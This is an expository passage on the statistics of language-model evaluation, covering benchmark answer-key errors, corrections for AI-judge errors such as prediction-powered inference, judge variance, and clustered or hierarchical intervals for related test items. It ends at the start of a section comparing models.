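Gema and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge for language models, contain errors. In the subjects with the most errors, there are enough to affect model rankings. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites that estimate and describes an audit of Arabic benchmarks that removed 5.3% of 69,168 items. The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across benchmarks.

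Error rates are higher on some very hard benchmarks, where few people can check the answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 expert-written questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. These counts don't mean that most of the answers were wrong, since the reviewers were deliberately cautious and some faults were only in the notation or the worked solution. In a separate review, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a wrong or unphysical reference answer for 16 of 99 physics questions from the same exam (16%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 10% to 25%).

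Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the question or answer had been wrong. Some of this gain could be artificial, because Zhai and colleagues used AI models' answers as evidence during the revision. Human experts made the final decisions, but the answer key may still have moved towards answers that models tend to give.

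FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Digital Applied (2026) reports that, according to Epoch AI, all scores rose while rankings stayed similar. This suggests that the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong.

Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail faulty tasks. The 82 faulty tasks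 are 16% of the 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review found 27.4%, and human engineers found 34.1%. Some of these faults raise scores because the tests are too weak to catch an incomplete solution. Models have reached a pass rate of 80.3%, but the maximum would be about 70% if the tests for the broken tasks rejected every solution.

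### Finding the wrong labels

Auditors often start with the items that models get wrong, so they mostly find label errors that lower scores. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows how much the correction method affects image classifiers' scores. When the auditors accepted additional labels while keeping the original ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. In another comparison, they also withdrew credit for naming objects that weren't in the picture, and accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit on 26% of its former errors but lost it on 13% of its former successes.

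The corrections changed the models' scores more than their ranking. On one sample, Kendall's tau between the original and corrected rankings was 0.90, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for wrong labels in the pattern of many models' answers. They give each item a curve for the probability that a model's answer matches the key:

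probability = c + (d − c) × σ( a × (ability − difficulty) )

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability, a sets how steep the curve is, c is the probability that a very weak model matches the key, and d is the same probability for an arbitrarily strong model. They fit each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often, which suggests that the key is wrong.

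They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Another AI model judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled, so a mistake common to strong models could have affected both the search and the check. Some of the errors came from older benchmarks whose labels the developers had copied unchanged.

Wrong labels can also help show that a model has learned a benchmark's answer key. One reward model (a model trained to score answers) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel consider this consistent with training on the benchmark's data or over-optimizing for the benchmark.

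To get an unbiased correction, an evaluator should have experts check a random sample of items, including ones the system got right. The evaluator can then treat the answer key as a fallible judge and correct for its errors with the same methods used for AI judges.

### When annotators disagree

For some items, no amount of checking produces an agreed label. If six of ten doctors see a disease in an X-ray, a majority vote records it as positive, exactly as if all ten had seen it. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, instead keep the 60% as a probability and calculate a "soft" area under the ROC curve:

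1. Sort the images by the classifier's score, highest first.
2. For every pair, multiply the probability that the higher-ranked image is positive by the probability that the lower-ranked one is negative.
3. Add up these products, and divide by the expected number of positives times the expected number of negatives.

Suppose that 100%, 60% and 0% of the doctors call three images positive. One classifier ranks the images in that order, and another swaps the first two. With majority labels, both have an area of 100%. With the percentages as labels, the soft area is 2.0/2.24 = 89% for the first classifier and 1.6/2.24 = 71% for the second. The highest possible soft area here is 89%, so a soft score isn't comparable with an ordinary one.

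Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on nine tasks, using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Soft metrics changed which network ranked first on several tasks, often to VGG-16, an old design. For collapsed lungs on X-rays, the ordinary area explained less than half of the variation in the soft area. Rankings also changed when the researchers fine-tuned the networks or compared models from a public leaderboard.

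With only four networks per task, some change in the rankings is unsurprising. Better evidence for soft metrics is that their rankings were more stable than those of ordinary metrics when the researchers resampled the annotations. But annotators, who were students in the skin-lesion data, can disagree either because the image is ambiguous or because some of them were careless, and simple averaging treats both cases alike.

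The soft area is a single number. An evaluator can get a distribution by drawing each disputed label at random according to its probability, as with missing labels.

### Correcting for an AI judge's errors

An AI judge makes two kinds of error. Its *sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the system's true accuracy is μ, the judge passes this share of answers:

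p = μ × sensitivity + (1 − μ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for μ gives the correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

μ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language models used as judges. Suppose a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 passes 70% of a system's answers. The corrected accuracy is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4/0.6, or about 67%.

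The shift is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. They cancel exactly at a true accuracy of 75%. If the true accuracy were 20%, the same judge would pass 42% of the answers. A true gain of 10 points would also raise the pass rate by only 6 points.

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have graded too. With n answers judged, and human grades for m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the delta method gives

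SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n + μ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ + (1 − μ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ ] / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

where s₁ is the sensitivity and s₀ the specificity. Only the first term shrinks as the judge grades more answers. With 50 human labels of each kind, the standard errors in the example are, in percentage points:

| Answers judged | Raw judge score | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
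| 10,000 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.9 |

To calculate the interval, Lee and colleagues first add about two passes and two fails to the judge's results, and one success and one failure to each group of human-labelled answers, much like the Agresti–Coull method. With 1,000 answers judged, the 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%. The Wilson interval for the raw judge score, from 67% to 73%, is much narrower but doesn't account for the judge's errors.

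They simulated a judge with this sensitivity and specificity at 21 true accuracies, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The raw score's interval almost never contained the true accuracy except at a few of the 21 values, while the corrected interval's coverage stayed close to 95%. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the corrected interval's coverage was 95% to 99% for six models. However, these intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they were not very informative despite their good coverage.

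In the example, the judge isn't worth using, because 100 random human labels on their own would give a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 5.9 for the corrected judge estimate. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% for this correction to be more precise than human labels alone. Below that, it is never more precise, whatever the true accuracy. At 90%, it is more precise for true accuracies between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

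### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same human labels. It works like this:

1. The judge grades all 10,000 answers and passes 70% of them.
2. People grade a random 100 of these answers and pass 67. The judge passed 70 of the same 100.
3. The correction is the human average minus the judge's average on those 100 answers, or −3 points.
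4. Adding the correction to the judge's average on all the answers gives 67%.

The judge's average would be precise but biased on its own. The correction removes the bias, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction:

SE = √[ variance of judge's grades / n + variance of (human grade − judge's grade) / m ]

Suppose the judge wrongly passed ten of the 100 answers and wrongly failed seven. The correct label minus the judge's label is then −1 for ten answers, +1 for seven and 0 for the rest, so the variance of this difference is 0.17 − 0.03² = 0.169. The standard error is √(0.21/10,000 + 0.169/100), or 4.1 points.

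A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's grades by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the calculation. The evaluator estimates the weight from the data, and a poor judge gets a weight near 0. Here are the standard errors from the same 100 human labels:

| Method | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.7 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 6.2 |
| PPI | 4.1 |
| PPI++ | 3.7 |

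The sensitivity–specificity correction does worst because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the direct evidence that people passed 67 of 100 randomly chosen answers. Its advantage is that the labelled answers don't have to be a random sample of the test. They can come from an older dataset with a different share of right answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on that dataset and the test.

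PPI fails in that situation. Suppose the test's true accuracy is 50%, but the human labels come from data where 75% of answers are right. The judge in the example passes 60% of the test answers, and its errors cancel out on the labelled data, so PPI applies no correction and reports 60%. In a simulation of this kind of shift, Lee and colleagues found that PPI was biased and their own method was not. PPI or PPI++ is therefore better when people can label a random sample of the test, and the sensitivity–specificity correction is better when they can't.

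Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels PPI++ is worth:

effective labels = m / [ 1 − ρ²(1 − m/n) ]

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge grades. In the example ρ² is 0.37, so 100 labels are worth about 158. He advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, and not using the judge if it is below 0.2.

He also sets a minimum of 15 human labels for each system or condition and recommends at least 30. With few labels, the judge may match them all by luck. PPI then treats the judge as perfect, although by the rule of three, 30 agreements out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. He suggests adding two imaginary disagreements in opposite directions to prevent this. Developers also need separate labels for improving the judge's prompt, because reusing the same ones would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

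### Why high agreement isn't enough

Researchers often check an AI judge against some human labels, report high agreement, and then run statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice for conditions that were equally good. A test at the usual 5% level should find a difference in 5% of such cases, but with biased judges it found one far more often.

For ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The rate fell back to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a judge with high agreement has little random noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. For right-or-wrong grades, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still meant a false positive rate of about 37%. (Kappa is 1 for perfect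 agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.) These rates depend on the simulated biases, so they aren't predictions for any particular judge.

Arawjo found the same problem with 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). He then averaged the scores of six AI judges, whose agreement with the human scores was 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The raw judge scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges scored one topic too high. With PPI, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

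He repeated the corrected analysis with 300 different random samples of human labels, and 3.7% of them would have led to a false finding. Using only the human labels gave the same rate.

### How much uncertainty comes from the judge?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score. Another 16.7% arose because the judges disagreed more on some items than on others, and 12.4% because they reacted differently to the wording of the grading prompt.

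*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI products answer questions about office documents. Each product answered each question three times, and a panel of three AI judges graded every answer three times. The score's standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.45 points between answers and 0.15 to 0.18 points between gradings of the same answer. Randomness in the answers was therefore 1.6 to 3.1 times as large as judge noise.

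The results differ mainly because the studies varied different things. Messing measured the effect of switching judges, while Shaik and colleagues reran the same panel. A judge that is always too strict adds a lot of variance when judges are switched, but none when the same panel is rerun. When AILuminate's judges graded the same answer again, the variation contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, so the two studies agree about the effect of rerunning a judge. The AILuminate analysis also kept each answer fixed, so it couldn't measure randomness in the answers.

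The grading tasks differ too. The office judges checked whether an answer contained specific claims that experts had written in advance, which leaves less room for opinion than deciding whether a borderline reply is safe. Even so, a panel with one judge removed agreed with the full panel on only 78% to 89% of claims, and Gemini was stricter than the other two. The published intervals of plus or minus 0.6 to 1.1 points cover only variation between answers, and a different panel could have moved the scores by more than that.

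For an evaluator who wants results that don't depend on one choice of judge, the variance is roughly

item variance / items + judge variance / judges + item-by-judge variance / (items × judges)

With a single judge, adding items never reduces the middle term. Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, and that on Chatbot Arena data the coverage of ordinary intervals fell as the number of items grew. On AILuminate, going from one judge and one grading prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. But more judges help only if their errors differ. If all three are too lenient, the average will be precise but wrong, and only comparison with human labels can reveal the error.

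### Errors that the corrections miss

Both corrections treat human labels as the truth. Suppose people grade 5% of right answers as wrong and 5% of wrong answers as right. A system with a true accuracy of 90% would get a corrected score of about 86%, however many labels the evaluator collects. The audits of expert-written benchmarks suggest 5% is not a pessimistic assumption for hard questions. When graders disagree because a question has no clear answer, the corrected score estimates how often they would approve of the system's answers, which depends on who the graders are.

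The judge's errors can also differ between systems. For example, two systems might both be right 67% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for system A and 0.5 for system B, whose wrong answers are longer and sound more confident. The judge therefore passes 70% of A's answers and 77% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens the gap to 67% against 78%.

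Simulating random judge errors doesn't detect systematic bias. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), model rankings stayed stable across 1,000 simulations that flipped judge labels at random, but the paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias. Checking the judge's labels by hand is more informative. In *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, correcting the judge errors found in an audit moved none of five models by more than one rank.

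The safest approach is to collect human labels for every system and correct the judge's scores separately for each. Arawjo illustrates this with synthetic data on two versions of a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews. The judge favours long feedback, and one version writes more briefly than the other. In the judge's raw scores, the brief version was 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale. With 15 human labels per version, prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimated that it was 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32, close to the true lead of 1.5 points. The problem was not apparent from the overall agreement between the judge and the human grader, which was 0.83.

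## What if the test items are not independent of one another?

Test items that share a source, such as a reading passage, a problem template or a code repository, give overlapping information. A system that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so an evaluator learns less from five questions on one passage than from five questions on five passages. An interval for the population score that treats the questions as independent is therefore too narrow, sometimes several times too narrow.

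### The design effect

Call each group of related items a *cluster*. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance in item scores that lies between clusters:

ρ = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance)

ρ also equals the correlation between the scores on two items from the same cluster. It is 0 if the source makes no difference to the scores, and 1 if a system always gets a passage's questions either all right or all wrong.

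Suppose each cluster has m items, and each item's score has variance σ². The variance of a cluster's total score is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of different items:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the items were independent, the variance of the total score on a cluster of m items would be mσ², where σ² is the variance of the score on one item. The factor by which correlation within the cluster multiplies this variance is the *design effect*. Different clusters are independent, so the same factor multiplies the variance of the score on the whole test. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise score.

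If a test has 20 passages with five questions each, and the correlation ρ between questions on the same passage is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 100 questions then give about as much information as 45 independent ones. For a score of 80%, the standard error rises from 4.0 points to 5.9, and the Gaussian interval widens from 72%–88% to 68%–92%.

Writing five more questions for each of the original 20 passages would raise the effective sample size only to 54, and no number of extra questions could raise it above 20/0.3, or about 67. Adding 20 new passages with five questions each would raise it to 91.

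Some benchmarks come close to ρ = 1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90, so the design effect is about 40 and the benchmark is equivalent to about 130 independent questions. At 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation widens the interval from plus or minus 1.2 points to plus or minus 7.5.

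Repeated runs of one question also form a cluster, so pooling them as independent answers is a mistake. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 6,750 answers per model, from 30 runs of each of 225 short scenarios. At temperature zero the runs of a scenario are almost identical, so the pooled standard error would be about √30, or 5.5, times too small.

A small ρ also matters when the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers safety tests that generate many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

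The same paper cautions that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a rough approximation. Suppose a system produces no failures on 300 prompts, ten from each of 30 templates, with ρ = 0.1. The effective sample size is 158, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.9% on the failure rate. A *beta-binomial* model, which draws each template's failure rate from a beta distribution, gives a limit of about 1.4%. Ignoring the templates would give 1%.

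### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators rarely know ρ before a test. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which needs only the scores and a cluster label for each item:

SE (clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on item i of cluster c, and s̄ is the overall score. The triple sum covers every pair of different items in the same cluster. Its products are mostly positive if the system tends to do well or badly on whole clusters, and they average about zero if it doesn't.

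Apart from a negligible n − 1 correction, there is an easier way to get the same result:

1. For each cluster, subtract the expected number of right answers (the overall score times the cluster's size) from the actual number.
2. Square these differences and add them up.
3. Take the square root and divide by n.

Suppose a system correctly answers 80 of the 100 questions on the 20 passages. It gets all five questions right on 11 passages, four on three passages, three on another three, two on one passage, and one on the remaining two. The average is four correct answers per passage, so the squared differences from that average are 1, 0, 1, 4 and 9 for the five groups. Over all 20 passages, they add up to 11 + 0 + 3 + 4 + 18 = 36. The clustered standard error is √36/100, or 6.0 points.

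Miller gives real figures for Anthropic models on three benchmarks (standard errors in points):

| Benchmark | What the questions share | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A text passage | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A text passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

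DROP and RACE-H both test reading comprehension, but DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has only three or four. Miller therefore wants developers to report the number of clusters (here, passages) alongside the number of questions. He also concludes that Meta's published intervals for reading-comprehension tests of its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow.

The *cluster bootstrap* does the same job for metrics with no convenient formula. It draws whole clusters with replacement, keeps all the items in each, and recomputes the metric. If items are nested at several levels, such as runs within questions within passages, the evaluator should resample at the highest level that was itself sampled.

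Adjusting for related items sometimes changes nothing important. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects AI judges, first calculated intervals as if its items were unrelated, even though its 250 relevance items, for example, came from only 50 search topics. Resampling the sources instead of the items changed none of its conclusions. It also reports an easy mistake to make when adjusting. For two of the four tasks, a script ignored the field that recorded each item's source, so the intervals labelled "source-clustered" were identical to the original ones.

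### Too few clusters

Both methods use the clusters in the test to estimate how much clusters differ. When there are only a few clusters, the intervals are too narrow for the same two reasons as those from a bootstrap on a few items, with the number of clusters, R, in place of the number of items.

With R clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (R − 1)/R times what it should be, so it is 5% too small with 20 clusters and 50% too small with two. With a single cluster, the clustered standard error is exactly zero because the differences from the overall score cancel out, and every bootstrap resample is identical to the original data.

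The estimate is also unreliable, and the multiplier of 1.96 does not account for that. A *t* interval with R − 1 degrees of freedom would instead use 2.09 for 20 clusters and 12.7 for two.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on real results. The first benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school maths problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. Qiu had a small language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, answer 20 variants of each of 250 templates 64 times. Each simulated evaluation then drew 100 problems with a fixed mix of difficulty levels and 16 attempts at each problem. Only the number of templates changed:

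| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula has no term for shared templates. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance between problems, so a second variant of a template added little information. The 99% in the first row is above 95% because 100 templates are a large part of the pool of 250, and the ordinary interval has no finite-population correction.

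Qiu's second benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 Python repositories. Here ρ was only about 0.04. Qiu used the published results of 129 systems to simulate evaluations on 40 tasks. The standard deviation was 7.1 points with 40 random tasks and 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two repositories. Much of the difference between repositories came from task difficulty, and ρ fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for it.

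Even with such a low ρ, the cluster bootstrap failed when there were few repositories. Its coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one. With one repository, ordinary intervals had 83% coverage. Switching to a clustered method as a precaution can therefore make the interval worse.

### Borrowing ρ from earlier results

A test with two repositories can't show how much repositories differ, but older results might. Qiu tested whether a ρ estimated on separate data could predict the spread of a new evaluation. The simplest prediction multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of the design effect. A better one allows for the limited supply of sources. For a single difficulty level, with t of T sources and V of the N problems in each, it is

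variance = (1 − t/T) × σ_b² / t + [ (1 − V/N) × σ_w² + σ_a² ] / (tV)

where σ_b² is the variance between sources, σ_w² the variance within them, and σ_a² the noise from making a limited number of attempts. The table shows how many times larger the standard deviation is than for problems drawn one per template (GSM-Symbolic) or at random (SWE-bench):

| Design | Simple prediction | With limited supply | Measured |
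|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 templates × 10 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| SWE-bench, 8 repositories × 5 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench, 4 repositories × 10 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| SWE-bench, 2 repositories × 20 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench, 1 repository × 40 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

The GSM-Symbolic predictions used 15 of the original maths questions, and the measurements used the other 85. The SWE-bench predictions used ten randomly chosen systems, though predictions from three were nearly as good. The reported figures are medians. The GSM-Symbolic prediction was off by up to 16% in individual repetitions, and ρ on SWE-bench ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across systems, so the predictions describe a typical system. Qiu tested only one small model on GSM-Symbolic, so there is no evidence yet that the ρ of 0.74 would hold for a stronger one.

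The ratio of 0.96 is correct. Only ten repositories have five or more tasks, so a test with eight of them covers nearly all the available variety, and more evenly than a random draw would.

Qiu also used the ρ from the separate data to widen the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). Coverage for accuracy rose to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic and to between 94% and 95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. The right factor here is the simple one, 2.8 for ten templates, rather than the 3.5 in the table, which is relative to an evaluation whose spread is already smaller because it used much of the pool.

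The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Estimates of ρ for this metric ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on which 15 questions were used. Using 24 questions raised coverage with ten templates to 82%. Qiu suspects that the formula may also miss something about this metric, and advises labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

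The pass@16 results looked better in an earlier version of the analysis, in which Qiu split the templates at random within each difficulty level. The easy and hard templates come from the same 100 original questions, so most of the questions used for the prediction were also in the data used to check it. Splitting by original question left the accuracy results unchanged but lowered pass@16 coverage from 80% to 76% with ten templates. Some of that drop may have occurred because there were fewer distinct questions for estimating ρ.

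The results suggest planning a test around as many sources as possible. If an evaluator is limited to 20 templates, doubling the variants of each from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. Collecting separate data for a single evaluation isn't worthwhile, since Qiu's data took 2,560 model calls and the evaluation itself took 1,600. Using such data makes sense when a team tests many versions of a model or when earlier results are already public.

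### A good fit doesn't identify the cause

Qiu ran the same analysis on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with no shared sources. The problems were instead grouped by the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level, and each simulated test took all the problems from 12 groups. The formula seemed to work. It predicted that the standard deviation would be 3.1 times as large, and the measured ratio was 2.9. Widening the intervals raised coverage from 58% to 95%.

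But the scores varied because some tests happened to contain more hard problems than others, and there was no overlap in information to correct for. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels the same in every test, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. The design effect is an accounting identity, so it fits whenever *any* grouping explains some of the variance. An evaluator should first fix the mix of subjects and difficulty, then estimate ρ for the sources that still vary.

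This is a reason to be cautious about methods that find clusters automatically. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and fits a Bayesian model to the groups. This is useful when nobody recorded the sources, but similar prompts may share only a topic. The paper also uses the number of groups as the effective sample size, which would be right only if ρ were 1. In the earlier example with 20 passages, the effective sample size would be 20 instead of 45.

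### A Bayesian model for clusters

Bowyer and colleagues propose a beta-binomial model in which every cluster has its own success rate:

- The overall accuracy θ has a uniform prior.
- A second parameter, d, controls how similar the clusters are. Its prior is a Gamma(1, 1) distribution.
- The success rate of each cluster comes from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), which has mean θ.
- Each answer in a cluster is right with that cluster's success rate.

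In this model, ρ = 1/(1 + d). A computer fits the model by drawing 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors and weighting each pair by the probability, under that pair, of the observed number of right answers in every cluster. It then resamples the values of θ according to these weights, and the percentiles of the resampled values form the credible interval. The calculation takes a few lines of code and runs in a fraction of a second.

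In simulations with small tests, this was the only method with the right coverage at every test size. Gaussian intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely, whether they used ordinary or clustered standard errors. The Wilson interval, which ignores clusters, also did badly.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated the data from the same model they then fitted, as in their other experiments, which guarantees good average coverage. They repeated their earlier checks with a wrong prior for θ, and coverage stayed close to nominal, but these checks changed only the overall accuracy. They didn't test a wrong prior for d, or cluster success rates that don't follow a beta distribution.

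The prior for d could easily be wrong, because it assumes strong clustering. It implies a 63% chance that ρ is above 0.5 and about a 0.01% chance that it is below 0.1. For SWE-bench, where ρ is about 0.04, almost none of the 10,000 draws would be near that value, and the interval would probably be too wide. A prior that allows larger values of d would fix this, and so would basing the prior on earlier results, as Qiu does with ρ.

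The comparison also omits stronger methods. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method for this kind of data, but Qiu cites two small-sample corrections from econometrics: a bias-reduced variance estimator called CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap. For a test with few clusters, the Bayesian model still seems preferable to the plain clustered standard error, as long as the evaluator reports the prior for d.

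### Hierarchical models at the UK AI Security Institute

The beta-binomial model is a simple *hierarchical model*, meaning one in which each group's parameters come from a shared distribution. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published software called *HiBayES* for fitting such models. It reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which allows several levels, such as questions within benchmarks within domains. The model pulls each group's estimate towards the average of related groups, most strongly where there is little data. This is called *partial pooling*.

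One example from Luettgau and colleagues is GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task for each model and setting. Agents usually succeeded on all their attempts at a task or failed on all of them. A binomial model fits this pattern poorly. A beta-binomial model with a separate success rate for each task did much better on a measure of how well each model would predict new data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the beta-binomial model for agent evaluations in general.

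Another example shows how much the priors can matter when there are few groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because most of the questions are reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with a wide interval. But two domains provide very little information about how much domains differ in general, so most of that information has to come from the prior. On the log-odds scale, the model's prior gives about 95% probability to a standard deviation between domains of less than 0.2, but the two scores are 1.8 apart. The interval for overall performance therefore depends heavily on a prior that fits the data poorly.

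Luettgau and colleagues compare how well their models fit, but they don't test whether the intervals contain known true values. Their claim that the method is robust with fewer than 20 data points is plausible, but these examples don't establish it.

### Are subjects and repositories clusters?

Benchmark developers often choose a fixed list of subjects. Whether to treat the subjects as clusters depends on which score the evaluator wants to estimate. Suppose a test has ten subjects with 100 questions each, the average accuracy is 70%, and the subjects' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points.

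- If the claim is about *these ten subjects*, another test would have new questions but the same subjects. Only the variance within subjects counts, and the standard error is √(0.20/1,000) = 1.4 points.
- If the claim is about *subjects like these*, another test would have different subjects as well. The standard error is √(0.01/10 + 0.20/1,000) = 3.5 points.

In the first case, the subjects are *strata*, groups that all appear in every repetition, and treating them as clusters would make the interval about two and a half times too wide. In the second case, ignoring the clusters would make the interval much too narrow. An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by treating subjects as strata and the passages within each subject as clusters.

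*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) treats the list of subjects as fixed in its main analysis, then resamples the subjects of MMLU as a check. Resampling subjects changes the population that the results refer to, and the paper doesn't claim that the subjects are a random sample of all knowledge. Resampling subjects instead of questions raised the median correlation between the scores of five versions of a model from 0.46 to 0.92.

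Tiny correlations can also produce large design effects when each subject has many questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked at score differences between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. The median ρ was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. The design effect was 31.5 for one pair of models whose difference came mainly from particular subjects. These estimates are quite uncertain because there are only 14 clusters.

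For most benchmarks, the sensible default is to treat passages, templates and other interchangeable sources as clusters, and subjects and difficulty levels as strata. Repositories are harder to classify because readers want to know how well a system would do on their own code, but SWE-bench's 12 hand-picked repositories are a weak basis for an interval that covers other repositories. An evaluator who needs such an interval should test on more repositories.

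## Is one model better than another?

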